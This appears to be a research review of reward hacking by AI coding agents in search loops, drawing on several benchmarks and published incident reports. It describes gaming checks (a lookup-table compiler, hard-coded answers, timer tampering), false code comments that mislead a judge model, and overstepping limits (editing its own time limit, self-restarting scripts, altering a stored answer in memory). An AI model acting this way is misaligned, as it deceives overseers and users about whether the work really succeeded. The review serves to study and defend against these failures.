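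Wrong programs from all three models rarely passed the CodeContests tests, and resampling worked better there. In Iyengar's calculations, the success rate on new problems rose from 3% to 15% as the budget grew from the equivalent of four attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model to the equivalent of 256. On most problems no wrong programs passed, but on a few problems many did. The loop can therefore be unreliable on a few problems even when the average false-positive rate is low.

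A developer who switches to a stronger model in a loop should measure the tests' false-positive rate again. The only way to make a suite of pass-or-fail tests stricter is to add or improve tests because, unlike a reward model, it has no score threshold to raise.

### Faults in the tests themselves

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that resampling code can work. The researchers gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, up to 250 independent attempts at each of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite. These problems are real bug reports and requests from open-source projects, and a solution has to pass the project's tests. The share of problems with at least one passing attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt.

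With only five attempts, the DeepSeek model solved more problems than stronger models did with one attempt in the same software. It solved 29.6% of the problems for about $11, while GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

The finding that some weak models can't catch up at any budget applies only when the weak model's precision ceiling is below the strong model's accuracy. The gap between these models was fairly small, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict it. Brown and colleagues also used the same tests to select programs and to grade them, so they couldn't detect programs that passed the tests but were still wrong. Smith and colleagues had criticized research on automated repair for the same weakness.

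Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of problems in SWE-bench Lite had "flaky" tests, which can give different results when run twice on the same program. Some of these tests occasionally rejected the official solution. Two problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official solutions sorted the items, but some of the model's programs didn't, so they passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order. The overall results were similar when all the problems with flaky tests were left out.

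A retry loop makes flaky tests more harmful because each retry gives a wrong program another chance to pass. Suppose every attempt at a problem produces a wrong program that passes in 2% of test runs. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but over 250 attempts there is a 99% chance that at least one will pass. A second, independent test run on the accepted program would catch nearly all such cases.

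Some tests in CodeContests rejected correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 problems and found that the tests for 35 of those problems rejected at least one solution. Some problems allowed several correct outputs, but their tests accepted only one. Other tests used inputs that the problem statement ruled out, such as zero where the input had to be positive. On these problems, the loop selects for correct programs that also produce the expected output, which Brown and colleagues describe as partly "rolling the dice". This wastes attempts and can lower the precision ceiling.

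### Larger programs and tests the model can see

HumanEval has short problems and human-written tests, but a coding agent usually has to change a large program, and a model may also write the tests. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, studied this case using 449 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set that people had checked for quality. One system used a language model to write a patch for each problem, and another wrote a test meant to reproduce the reported bug. The project's own tests, which stayed hidden, determined whether the patch was correct.

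With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model-written test, but 50 of them (22%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. The model-written test was still useful, since about half of all Claude's patches in this system failed the hidden tests. It also tended to run less of the changed code when the patch was wrong. These models are outdated, and a stronger model may write better tests as well as better patches, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

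Up to this point in the study, the model wrote each patch without seeing the test. The same is true of the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues. Each attempt was independent, and the model received no error messages and could not edit the tests. Wrong programs got through because the loop selected them, not because the model had tailored them to the tests. A possible exception is HumanEval, whose tests are public, so some models may have learned them in training. Stroebl and colleagues didn't investigate this.

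Ahmed and colleagues then removed this separation. For the 220 problems where Claude's patch had not passed the test, they showed the model the test and its results, and let it revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. This produced 22 more passes, but about two thirds of them failed the hidden tests. Overall, the share of passing patches that were wrong rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o. In one case, the model added three text replacements in a row that served only to satisfy the test.

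Seeing the test may not be the main reason for the high failure rate. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from Claude during revision, 13 of the 18 new passes were wrong. When they also withheld the extra information about the failure, 8 of 14 were wrong. These samples are too small to distinguish the conditions reliably. Problems reached this stage only if the first patch had failed the test, so they were probably harder than average. In the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, one failed test lowers the number of correct programs accepted for each wrong one from 5.1 to 1.4.

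## Experiments with coding agents inside a search loop

In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, a model revised a single patch up to 15 times, but an outer search loop can keep a coding agent working on a whole program for hours. The loop shows the agent the test results at every step and selects which version it edits next. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the resulting programs work in situations that the visible tests don't cover.

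### The SpecBench tasks and loops

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, the smallest of which is a JSON parser and the largest an operating-system kernel. Each task has a reference solution that passes every test, with about 1,500 lines of code for the parser and 110,000 for the kernel. The agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and a set of visible tests that it can run as it works. A second set of tests is hidden from both the agent and the loop.

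Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests combine features, as real users would. In the task of building an SQL database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A single held-out query may need all three. The specification requires the features to work together, so Zhao and colleagues argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements. They measure the difference between the two scores:

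gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

A program that passes every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 points between the two scores. A small gap is a good sign only if both scores are high, because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with models from several Chinese developers. Much stronger models have since replaced most of these. Each agent worked inside one of three outer loops.

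| Loop | What the agent edits next | What the loop returns |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Usually the program with the highest visible score | The program with the highest visible score |
| Linear | The latest program | The last program, whatever its score |
| Autoresearch | The next version in a single chain, with the best one kept | The program with the highest visible score |

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) designed AIDE, the most elaborate of the three, for machine-learning experiments. It stores every program in a tree, where each new version branches off from the one it modifies. AIDE follows a fixed rule, prompting the model for new drafts until it has a set number, then for repairs to programs that crash, up to a limit. Otherwise it prompts for an improvement, typically to the best working program. In the original version, each improvement is a single change, so that its effect on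 the score is easy to measure. In SpecBench, the agent has access to the history of its current branch but not to the other branches.

Linear is another name for the "Ralph Wiggum" loop. Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, adds to this loop a record of the best version so far.

Linear is a useful comparison because it never chooses between candidates. Any gap it produces must come from the agent, which sees the visible tests and tries to pass them.

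### Visible and held-out scores

In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000.

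Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the possible interactions between features, which multiply much faster than the features themselves. Sparser testing of the large programs could also contribute. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the larger tasks' reference solutions are about nine times as long. Test density therefore falls from about ten visible tests per 1,000 lines to about one. The experiment can't show whether a large program with proportionally more tests would have the same problem. Size also predicts the result of any one run poorly, accounting for only about a fifth of the variation.

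Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, though no model eliminated the gap. The stronger models' visible scores were about the same as those of weaker models, but they passed more held-out tests. This agrees with the earlier finding on HumanEval that a stronger model's accepted programs are more often correct.

None of the three loops was consistently the worst. With Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 points under all three. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest held-out score and Autoresearch produced the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of loop matters less than the choice of model.

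Most of Claude Code's gap seems to have arisen when the agent wrote and revised code to pass the tests it could see. Selection between candidates does not seem to have been the main source, because Linear, which doesn't select, did about as badly as the others.

#### More search steps

Running a loop for longer didn't reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap's average across the middle half of runs and its 90th percentile. This average never reached zero. It rose in the later steps under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The 90th percentile stayed high throughout and often increased.

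A program can improve even as the gap between its visible and held-out scores grows. If its visible score rises from 60% to 90% and its held-out score from 50% to 65%, the gap grows from 10 points to 25. The user has a better program, but the visible score is now a less accurate guide to its quality.

Zhao and colleagues saw a clearer trend in an earlier study, which they include as an appendix. They used an AIDE-style tree search to speed up GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The search scored each kernel by its speed in isolation. The researchers then used the kernel to train a complete model and measured whether training became faster. After 10 steps, the kernel was faster in isolation but did not speed up training on 26.4% of tasks. After 100 steps, that share had risen to 57.8%.

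This measure is strict, because a kernel that does a small part of the work could be truly faster without measurably speeding up the whole training run. But that doesn't easily explain why the share doubled as the search continued. More likely, the easy, genuine improvements came first, and later steps mostly found changes that helped only in the isolated test.

### The compiler and the lookup table

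In one SpecBench run, the agent (Codex) and the search loop around it (AIDE) contributed separately to a failure while working on a C compiler.

Codex first wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines. Its performance was mediocre, but it passed 43% of the held-out tests, compared with 53% of the visible ones.

At a later step, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine. It recorded each program's output in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a hash (a short fingerprint) of the program's source code. The new "compiler" hashed whatever code it received, looked up the stored output, and produced a program that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

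AIDE compared the visible scores, 97% and 53%, and chose the table.

Codex wrote the table on its own initiative. AIDE's prompts only request a better program, and Codex had to work out that the tests used fixed inputs whose outputs it could obtain in advance. AIDE then discarded a working compiler in favour of the table, which couldn't compile anything new. If AIDE had ranked candidates by their held-out scores, the user would still have received the real compiler, even if Codex had written the same table.

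Giving the model a short horizon would not have prevented this. The step that produces the table also raises the score, so this is a large version of the single-step hacking that MONA doesn't remove.

One such program is enough, because AIDE will return the table once it has it, unless a legitimate program scores even higher. That becomes less likely as the task gets harder.

### What the gap includes

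Deliberate exploits like the table were rare. Zhao and colleagues found many more programs that handled each feature separately or failed on unusual cases. In one SQL database, joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups each worked alone, but the code for these features didn't share information, so the grouping code couldn't find a column that came from a joined table. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

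This program counts as reward hacking under the usual broad definition, because it scores well without achieving the goal. But Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. It may have been unable to make the features work together. The average gap therefore does not measure how often agents cheat, although the visible tests would mislead a user who relied on them, whether or not the agent cheated.

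Another example is Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers tested it against more than 900 C programs from GCC's test suite and never used SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 percentage points. The median gap for agents under AIDE on the same task was 55 points.

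Almost all of the compiler's failures involved invalid programs. For example, it accepted code that called a function with too many arguments instead of reporting an error. The GCC tests it had passed contained only valid programs, so passing them did not require these checks. Zhao and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, but it looks more like an ordinary omission. The comparison also favours this compiler, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the GCC suite that guided its development.

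All four SpecBench researchers work at Weco AI, which develops AIDE, and three of them helped write the original description of AIDE. They therefore had a commercial interest in the comparison between loops. The lookup table result is more credible because it reflects badly on their own product.

#### Adding tests that combine features

If agents neglect combinations of features because no visible test covers them, adding visible tests of combinations should help. Zhao and colleagues tried three versions of the visible suite and kept the held-out tests the same. The original tested features one at a time, the second added tests of several features together, and the third added combinations about as difficult as those in the held-out suite.

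When the agent could see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help an agent that can combine the features but hasn't been given a reason to. They think the agent working on the compiler struggled to satisfy many more tests that placed conflicting demands on closely connected code. Some combinations may have been too difficult for it.

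The SQL result is imprecise because the task has only 11 held-out tests. Each test is worth nine points, so the whole improvement is equivalent to about three tests. The gap between the visible and held-out scores can also shrink because the visible score falls, so a developer who tries this should check that the held-out score has risen.

### Cheating without an outer loop

Measuring how much a loop adds to cheating requires knowing how often agents cheat without one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems and made cheating easy. The agent could open the file containing the test inputs and expected outputs, and could edit the script that ran the tests. It had ten minutes to run the tests and revise its program, but no outer loop chose between attempts. The researchers held back up to ten tests per problem, and people reviewed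 the suspicious programs.

Cheating was rare on the 145 problems with clear and fair tests. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers on 0.7% of problems, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 2.1%. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, never hard-coded answers, though it once edited the test script and still submitted a correct program. Claude Code also used heuristics on 20.7% of problems, submitting partial solutions that might, for example, work on small inputs but return zero for all large ones.

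The other nine problems were ambiguous. Most had several correct answers, but the tests accepted only one, and the choice could be arbitrary. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

The difference is even greater among the programs that a loop would have accepted. On the clear problems, 276 submissions from the three agents passed the visible tests, and three of these were reward hacks. On the ambiguous problems, 13 submissions passed and eight were reward hacks. The second sample is very small, but the result fits the formula for the precision ceiling, which falls when honest programs rarely pass. The agents also seem to have tried to cheat more often when honest work kept failing.

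Some of the hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests. A retry loop would have returned only the exploits that worked.

*EvilGenie* also shows that a program can fail a held-out test without cheating. On the clear problems, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, three were heuristics, and two had hard-coded answers. Three other heuristic programs passed every held-out test even though they didn't solve the problem in general.

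These results are consistent with SpecBench. Both studies found deliberate exploits were rare on problems the agents could solve. Contest problems are also much shorter than a database or compiler, so an agent has fewer features to build separately and fail to connect.

### Selecting agents by a hidden grade

In *SpecBench*, the loop selected using tests that the agent could see. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also from Weco AI, describes AIDE², a system whose inner and outer loops use different scores. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a public score and then submits one program. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, which controls, for example, how it searches and what it remembers. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the research agent's submissions score higher on private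 data that the research agent never sees.

In one eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat one that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, a kind of task the outer loop hadn't used. They tested 38 pairs, each consisting of a kernel and a model that could use it. They counted a pair as reward hacking if the kernel appeared more than 2% faster in isolation but, during training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

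| Agent | Pairs with reward hacking | Approximate number out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| After 47 steps | 39% | 15 |
| After 85 steps | 32% | 12 |
| Agent developed by people | 39% | 15 |

Selection on a score therefore coincided with less reward hacking, although the score didn't measure reward hacking directly. This is possibly because agents that overfit the public score tend to submit programs that do badly on the private data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score could have kept them. Both scores are noisy, so some of these rewrites may have been unlucky rather than overfitted.

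The evidence that hidden grading caused the decline is suggestive at best, because it comes from one lineage of agents, and the final agent and the one developed by people differ by about three pairs. Srikanth and colleagues didn't identify which rewrites were responsible. One candidate is a sentence that the final agent adds to every request for code, and that a developer could write without any search. It is a reminder that a private test will determine the score and that general solutions are preferable.

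The final agent also patched a scoring script that, on one task, crashed when a single case failed and so failed every other case as well. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair also prevented the agent from losing marks, so selection for a higher grade would have favoured it anyway. The repair is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and it shows that a rewrite could affect how the system measured success.

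Other attempts to evolve the software around a model have gone less well. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that reached a perfect score on 30 security tasks through a reward hack, while the original software had a combined score of 46.7. Another search method repeatedly produced versions in which the search tasks' pattern of crashes was hard-coded, which would not have helped on different tasks.

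Selecting on separate tasks doesn't guarantee progress either. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that evolved agent harnesses on 45 command-line tasks, chose the best version on ten others, and tested it on another 34. Across three models, the average success rate on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after, so the apparent gains did not carry over. Ten tasks may be too few to identify a real improvement, or the changes may have helped only on the first 45.

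### Evolutionary search and independent sampling

Both AIDE and AIDE² build on earlier winners. If this makes exploits easier to find and spread, it matters how much useful progress it also brings. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared evolutionary search with asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best.

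Evolutionary search keeps a collection of programs and repeatedly asks a model to edit the better ones. Researchers usually compare methods by giving each the same number of attempts. But evolutionary attempts use more text, because each prompt includes the current program and some earlier ones. Oved and colleagues at IBM found that one evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample.

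One study tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Three tasks concerned computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions, and two were geometry problems. Each method ran 40 times on each task, with 200 rounds per run. For comparison, the researchers sampled 8,000 independent programs per task. They then gave evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of tokens and removed programs that had exploited the scoring.

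On 12 of the 15 combinations, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than that of independent sampling, and on one of these it was slightly lower. On the other three it was 23% to 28% higher. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think repeated editing keeps improving solutions to this problem, whereas on the others a fresh attempt is almost as good.

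The result depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two geometry problems. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution did 6% to 59% better than independent sampling on the three systems tasks. The comparison stopped while evolution was still improving and independent sampling had nearly levelled off, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution more.

#### An exploit that spread

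Before Oved and colleagues checked the programs, evolutionary search had its largest advantage over independent sampling on transaction scheduling, where one evolutionary method scored five times as high. That method's best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scorer measured speed and didn't check that every transaction was scheduled. When the researchers required all 300, the advantage fell from 406% to 2%.

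In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if one hacked program has an inflated score, the loop keeps choosing it as the parent of new programs, which inherit the hack, and the rest of the search becomes almost useless.

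Independent sampling can't spread an exploit in this way, because each attempt is generated without access to the others. It would still return an exploit if one appeared, since it also keeps the highest-scoring program. The fivefold advantage suggests that the exploit didn't appear among the independent programs. But only 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task ended with it, so this is weak evidence that evolution is more likely to discover exploits. The evidence that evolution copies them is much stronger.

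### How the results could fit together

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, partly because they measure different things. SpecBench's large gaps come mostly from incomplete programs, whereas EvilGenie's low rates on clear problems measure hard-coded answers and altered tests. An agent that rarely cheats can still leave a large gap. Claude Code's results on the two benchmarks illustrate this, although the models and tasks were different.

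The selection score could explain much of the remaining difference. AIDE kept the lookup table because it ranked programs by tests the agent had memorized. AIDE² ranked agents by data they couldn't memorize, and reward hacking declined. If so, a hidden score that is closer to the goal can make the same kind of search select against exploits. The hidden score must still measure something useful, and even that doesn't ensure improvement, since the success rate on the command-line tasks didn't change.

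Selection has little chance to favour exploits if they can't pass the scorer, or if honest programs already score as well. Oved and colleagues found no scoring exploits on the geometry problems, whose scorers checked that each answer was valid. The lookup table won on a task where the agent's honest program passed only about half the tests. Codex cheated on almost half of the ambiguous contest problems but on fewer than 1% of the clear ones.

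The result on equal token budgets suggests that, for short programs, developers can use independent sampling where it does nearly as well as search, and so avoid copying exploits from one program to the next. Choosing the best of 8,000 independent programs applies at most about eight nats of selection, while a search that builds on its winners can add more at every stage. Independent sampling is less realistic for an operating-system kernel, which an agent is unlikely to complete in one attempt.

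No study has yet varied these factors together. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks and token budget under four conditions. The agent would either make independent attempts or edit earlier winners, and the loop would select on either visible or hidden tests. Reviewers who did not know which condition each program came from would examine the returned programs and a random sample of everything the agent wrote. With independent attempts, the share of exploits in the random sample would measure the agent's tendency to cheat, and any higher share among the returned programs would measure the effect of selection. If hidden tests removed that difference but most programs still failed to combine features, the remaining problem would lie in how the agent works rather than in selection.

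## Reports from research practice and deployed systems

Many researchers and companies now use search loops, and some publish accounts of what went wrong. A good account shows that a loop can return a particular exploit and how the exploit works, but not how often this happens, because people tend to describe the surprising runs and rarely count the ordinary ones.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from many areas of machine learning. In 16 of them, the scientists involved told the story for the first time. The collection concentrates on surprises that came up during other research and mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Its cases are therefore closer to ordinary practice than staged tests are, but nobody knows how many comparable experiments produced no surprises.

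### Scores that leave out part of the task

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used evolutionary search on ten problems in computer-systems research. One was to write a fast algorithm that spreads the work of a "mixture-of-experts" language model evenly across GPUs. These models consist of many subnetworks called experts. Some experts get much more work than others, so operators place copies of the busy ones on several GPUs.

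The evaluator was a simulator that gave equal weight to the algorithm's speed and its balance factor, which is the average GPU load divided by the highest. The balance factor is 1 when every GPU does the same amount of work. The score didn't require the algorithm to keep all the experts in use, and the language model achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of them. The remaining few are presumably easy to spread evenly, but a real model would lose most of its experts.

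Cheng and colleagues corrected the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. They could easily understand the programs their searches produced, which makes this kind of fault easier to notice. The best algorithm for the same problem was a real improvement. It matched the balance of an unpublished implementation from a leading AI company and ran 13 times as fast, in 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

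The study also compared letting the model rewrite a whole program file with letting it make only small edits to a marked section. Full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot. In a task to assign models to GPUs cheaply, one rewrite deleted the variable that held the GPUs' memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. In another task, the model was supposed to improve only the function that chose routes for sending data between clouds, but a full rewrite left out some of the data, which reduced the apparent cost by 90%.

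If the memory limit lay outside the marked section, small edits couldn't have removed it, so restricting edits is an obvious countermeasure. But Cheng and colleagues give no counts for the comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown.

In experiments by Oved and colleagues, a transaction scheduler scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. A load balancer and a data-transfer program exploited the same flaw. In all three cases, the evaluator measured how efficiently the program did its work without checking that it had done all of it.

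### Approximate checks in mathematics

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding system from Google DeepMind, on 67 mathematical problems. In the mode they used most, each program it evolved was a search method that had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution so far. One call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates, all tested against the same evaluator.

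The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. The researchers had AlphaEvolve look for a counterexample. Computers usually store distances as rounded decimals, so the first evaluator counted distances as equal if they differed by only a very small amount. Terence Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, recalls that AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the corners in almost the same location. The differences between their distances were then too small for the evaluator to detect.

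The researchers changed the score to penalize polygons with very short sides. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, but none in which every corner had four. Mathematicians already knew that three was possible. The apparent counterexample had depended entirely on the tolerance.

Other problems needed similar precautions, including one that asks for the largest sofa that can move around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a series of positions, so an evaluator that checked only those positions could miss a collision between them. The researchers therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve came very close to the best known shape for the original problem and found a new shape for a three-dimensional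 version. Tao says that designing evaluators without such loopholes took a non-trivial amount of human effort.

Despite the exploits, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). These figures describe results after the researchers had repaired their evaluators, so they don't show how often the first version of an evaluator was sound.

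### The GPU kernel that inherited the right answer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined a language model with evolutionary search to write faster GPU kernels. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. The system's evaluator ran each kernel, compared its output with that of a trusted reference program, and measured its speed.

*Kevin* (2025), a study of training models to write kernels, explains a flaw in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. The test ran the reference program immediately before the new kernel, and the system can reuse memory without erasing it. The new kernel could therefore receive memory that already contained the correct answer. It could then pass the comparison after computing only part of the answer, or none of it, and would appear extremely fast because it had done so little work. *Hardening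 Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) links this exploit to one of Sakana's kernels, which was supposed to multiply triangular matrices.

Outsiders noticed the problem when they couldn't verify the speedups Sakana AI had claimed. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". *Kevin* closed this loophole by running the new kernel before the reference program, when memory held no correct answer to reuse.

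Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), the follow-up reduced the overall speedup reported across 200 KernelBench tasks from 3.13 times to 1.49 times, which left less than a quarter of the apparent gain.

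Writing GPU kernels is one of the few areas where researchers have also counted exploits. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another set of kernel-writing tasks, inspected every submission from its agents with automatic checks and a language model, and rejected 589 (14.5%).

| Most common exploits | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
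| Altering the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work where the timer didn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Storing correct outputs and replaying them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

These exploits differ in seriousness. A kernel with reduced precision still does the calculation, and some users might accept the result, whereas replaying stored outputs resembles the lookup-table compiler in SpecBench. The 14.5% is a share of all submissions. Without the checks, a loop that kept the fastest kernel could have returned exploits more often than that, because most exploits make a kernel look faster.

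*CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a later search loop. When the loop rechecked kernels that had set a new best score, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed. Those kernels had already passed a correctness test, so the 1.8% doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier figure, and a kernel can fail the recheck because of an ordinary bug. For a time, the loop's own scorer also wrongly counted an evaluation as correct even if it had run fewer test cases than it should have.

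### Evaluators within a program's reach

*AI Finds A Way* describes ACES, a system that generated programming puzzles and tried to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. One language model wrote each puzzle, and a second acted as the judge, reading the code and labelling the skills needed to solve it. The label determined the puzzle's place in the archive.

The researchers found the flaw while testing a version that started with only three puzzles. The first model had begun adding code comments claiming that a puzzle needed certain advanced skills, even when the code was a simple, unrelated script. The second model copied these claims into its labels. The archive seemed to be filling with varied and difficult puzzles, but many were in the wrong place. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before the second model read the code.

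Dharna and colleagues describe the first model as lying. The archive would have favoured such puzzles whatever the reason for the comments, since a false comment could put a simple puzzle in an empty place. The `/goal` command in Claude Code could have a similar weakness, because its judge is given only what the working model has put into the conversation.

AlphaEvolve exploited a model in its evaluator too. In one game, its programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and they could pay to put simple questions to a cheap language model that had been given the answer. The researchers instructed this model never to reveal the function, but certain questions led it to mention the formula. Soon the highest-scoring programs were those that extracted the formula fastest. Georgiev and colleagues then limited the model's replies to "yes" and "no". This stopped the leak, but the model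 often answered harder questions incorrectly, which made the score noisy. Dharna and colleagues also report that a search for weaknesses in another model's safeguards ended up fooling its own judge.

A program can sometimes tamper with its own evaluation. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, evolved programs and compared their outputs with a stored correct answer. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch found this answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. He thinks loops that run model-written code are especially prone to reward hacking because the code can interfere with its surroundings in so many ways.

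A model can sometimes also change the limits on its own loop. Sakana's AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, had two hours to complete each run of its code. After one experiment ran out of time, the system edited the code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script start itself repeatedly until it crashed. A limit on time or attempts is often the last protection against a loop that never succeeds, so it should be set where the model can't edit it.

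### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in full detail. The Lean software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Users still need to check that the proof doesn't rely on extra unproved assumptions, and the software could contain a bug, but the false-positive rate is close to zero.

When the verifier's false-positive rate is zero, every answer it accepts is correct, however rarely the model succeeds. Suppose a model writes a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts. After 30,000 independent attempts, there is a 95% chance that the loop has found one. If the verifier instead accepted 2% of wrong answers, as in the earlier example, only one accepted answer in 200 would be correct.

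Long searches can therefore work very well with a proof checker. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, and its companion AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, in the silver-medal range. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that they took much longer than human contestants are allowed. The extra time doesn't make a checked proof less reliable. Dharna and colleagues report that AI systems have since solved some important open problems autonomously.

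Georgiev and colleagues used Lean to check one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries. The problem, set in a number system with finitely many elements, was to find small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a promising three-dimensional construction, a second system, Deep Think, wrote an ordinary proof that it worked, and AlphaProof turned this into a Lean proof. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it themselves.

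A search can also use a fast, approximate score and leave strict checking until the end. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better upper limit on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices must grow with their size. The search used ordinary rounded arithmetic, and the researchers then converted the result to exact fractions and confirmed that it still met every condition. This check would have failed if the result had depended on rounding errors.

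#### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker verifies the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for natural numbers without requiring them to be positive is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A loop that looked for either a proof or a disproof would find this counterexample almost immediately. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

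The Erdős Problems website, run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, records a case of this kind from November 2025. Problem 124 asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases. Erdős's papers contain an easier version, which allows the number 1 as a power of each base, and a harder one, which doesn't. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a valid Lean proof of the easier version, but the harder one remained unsettled. Without the 1s, powers of even bases can't add up to an odd number, so the harder version also needs a condition on the bases' common factors.

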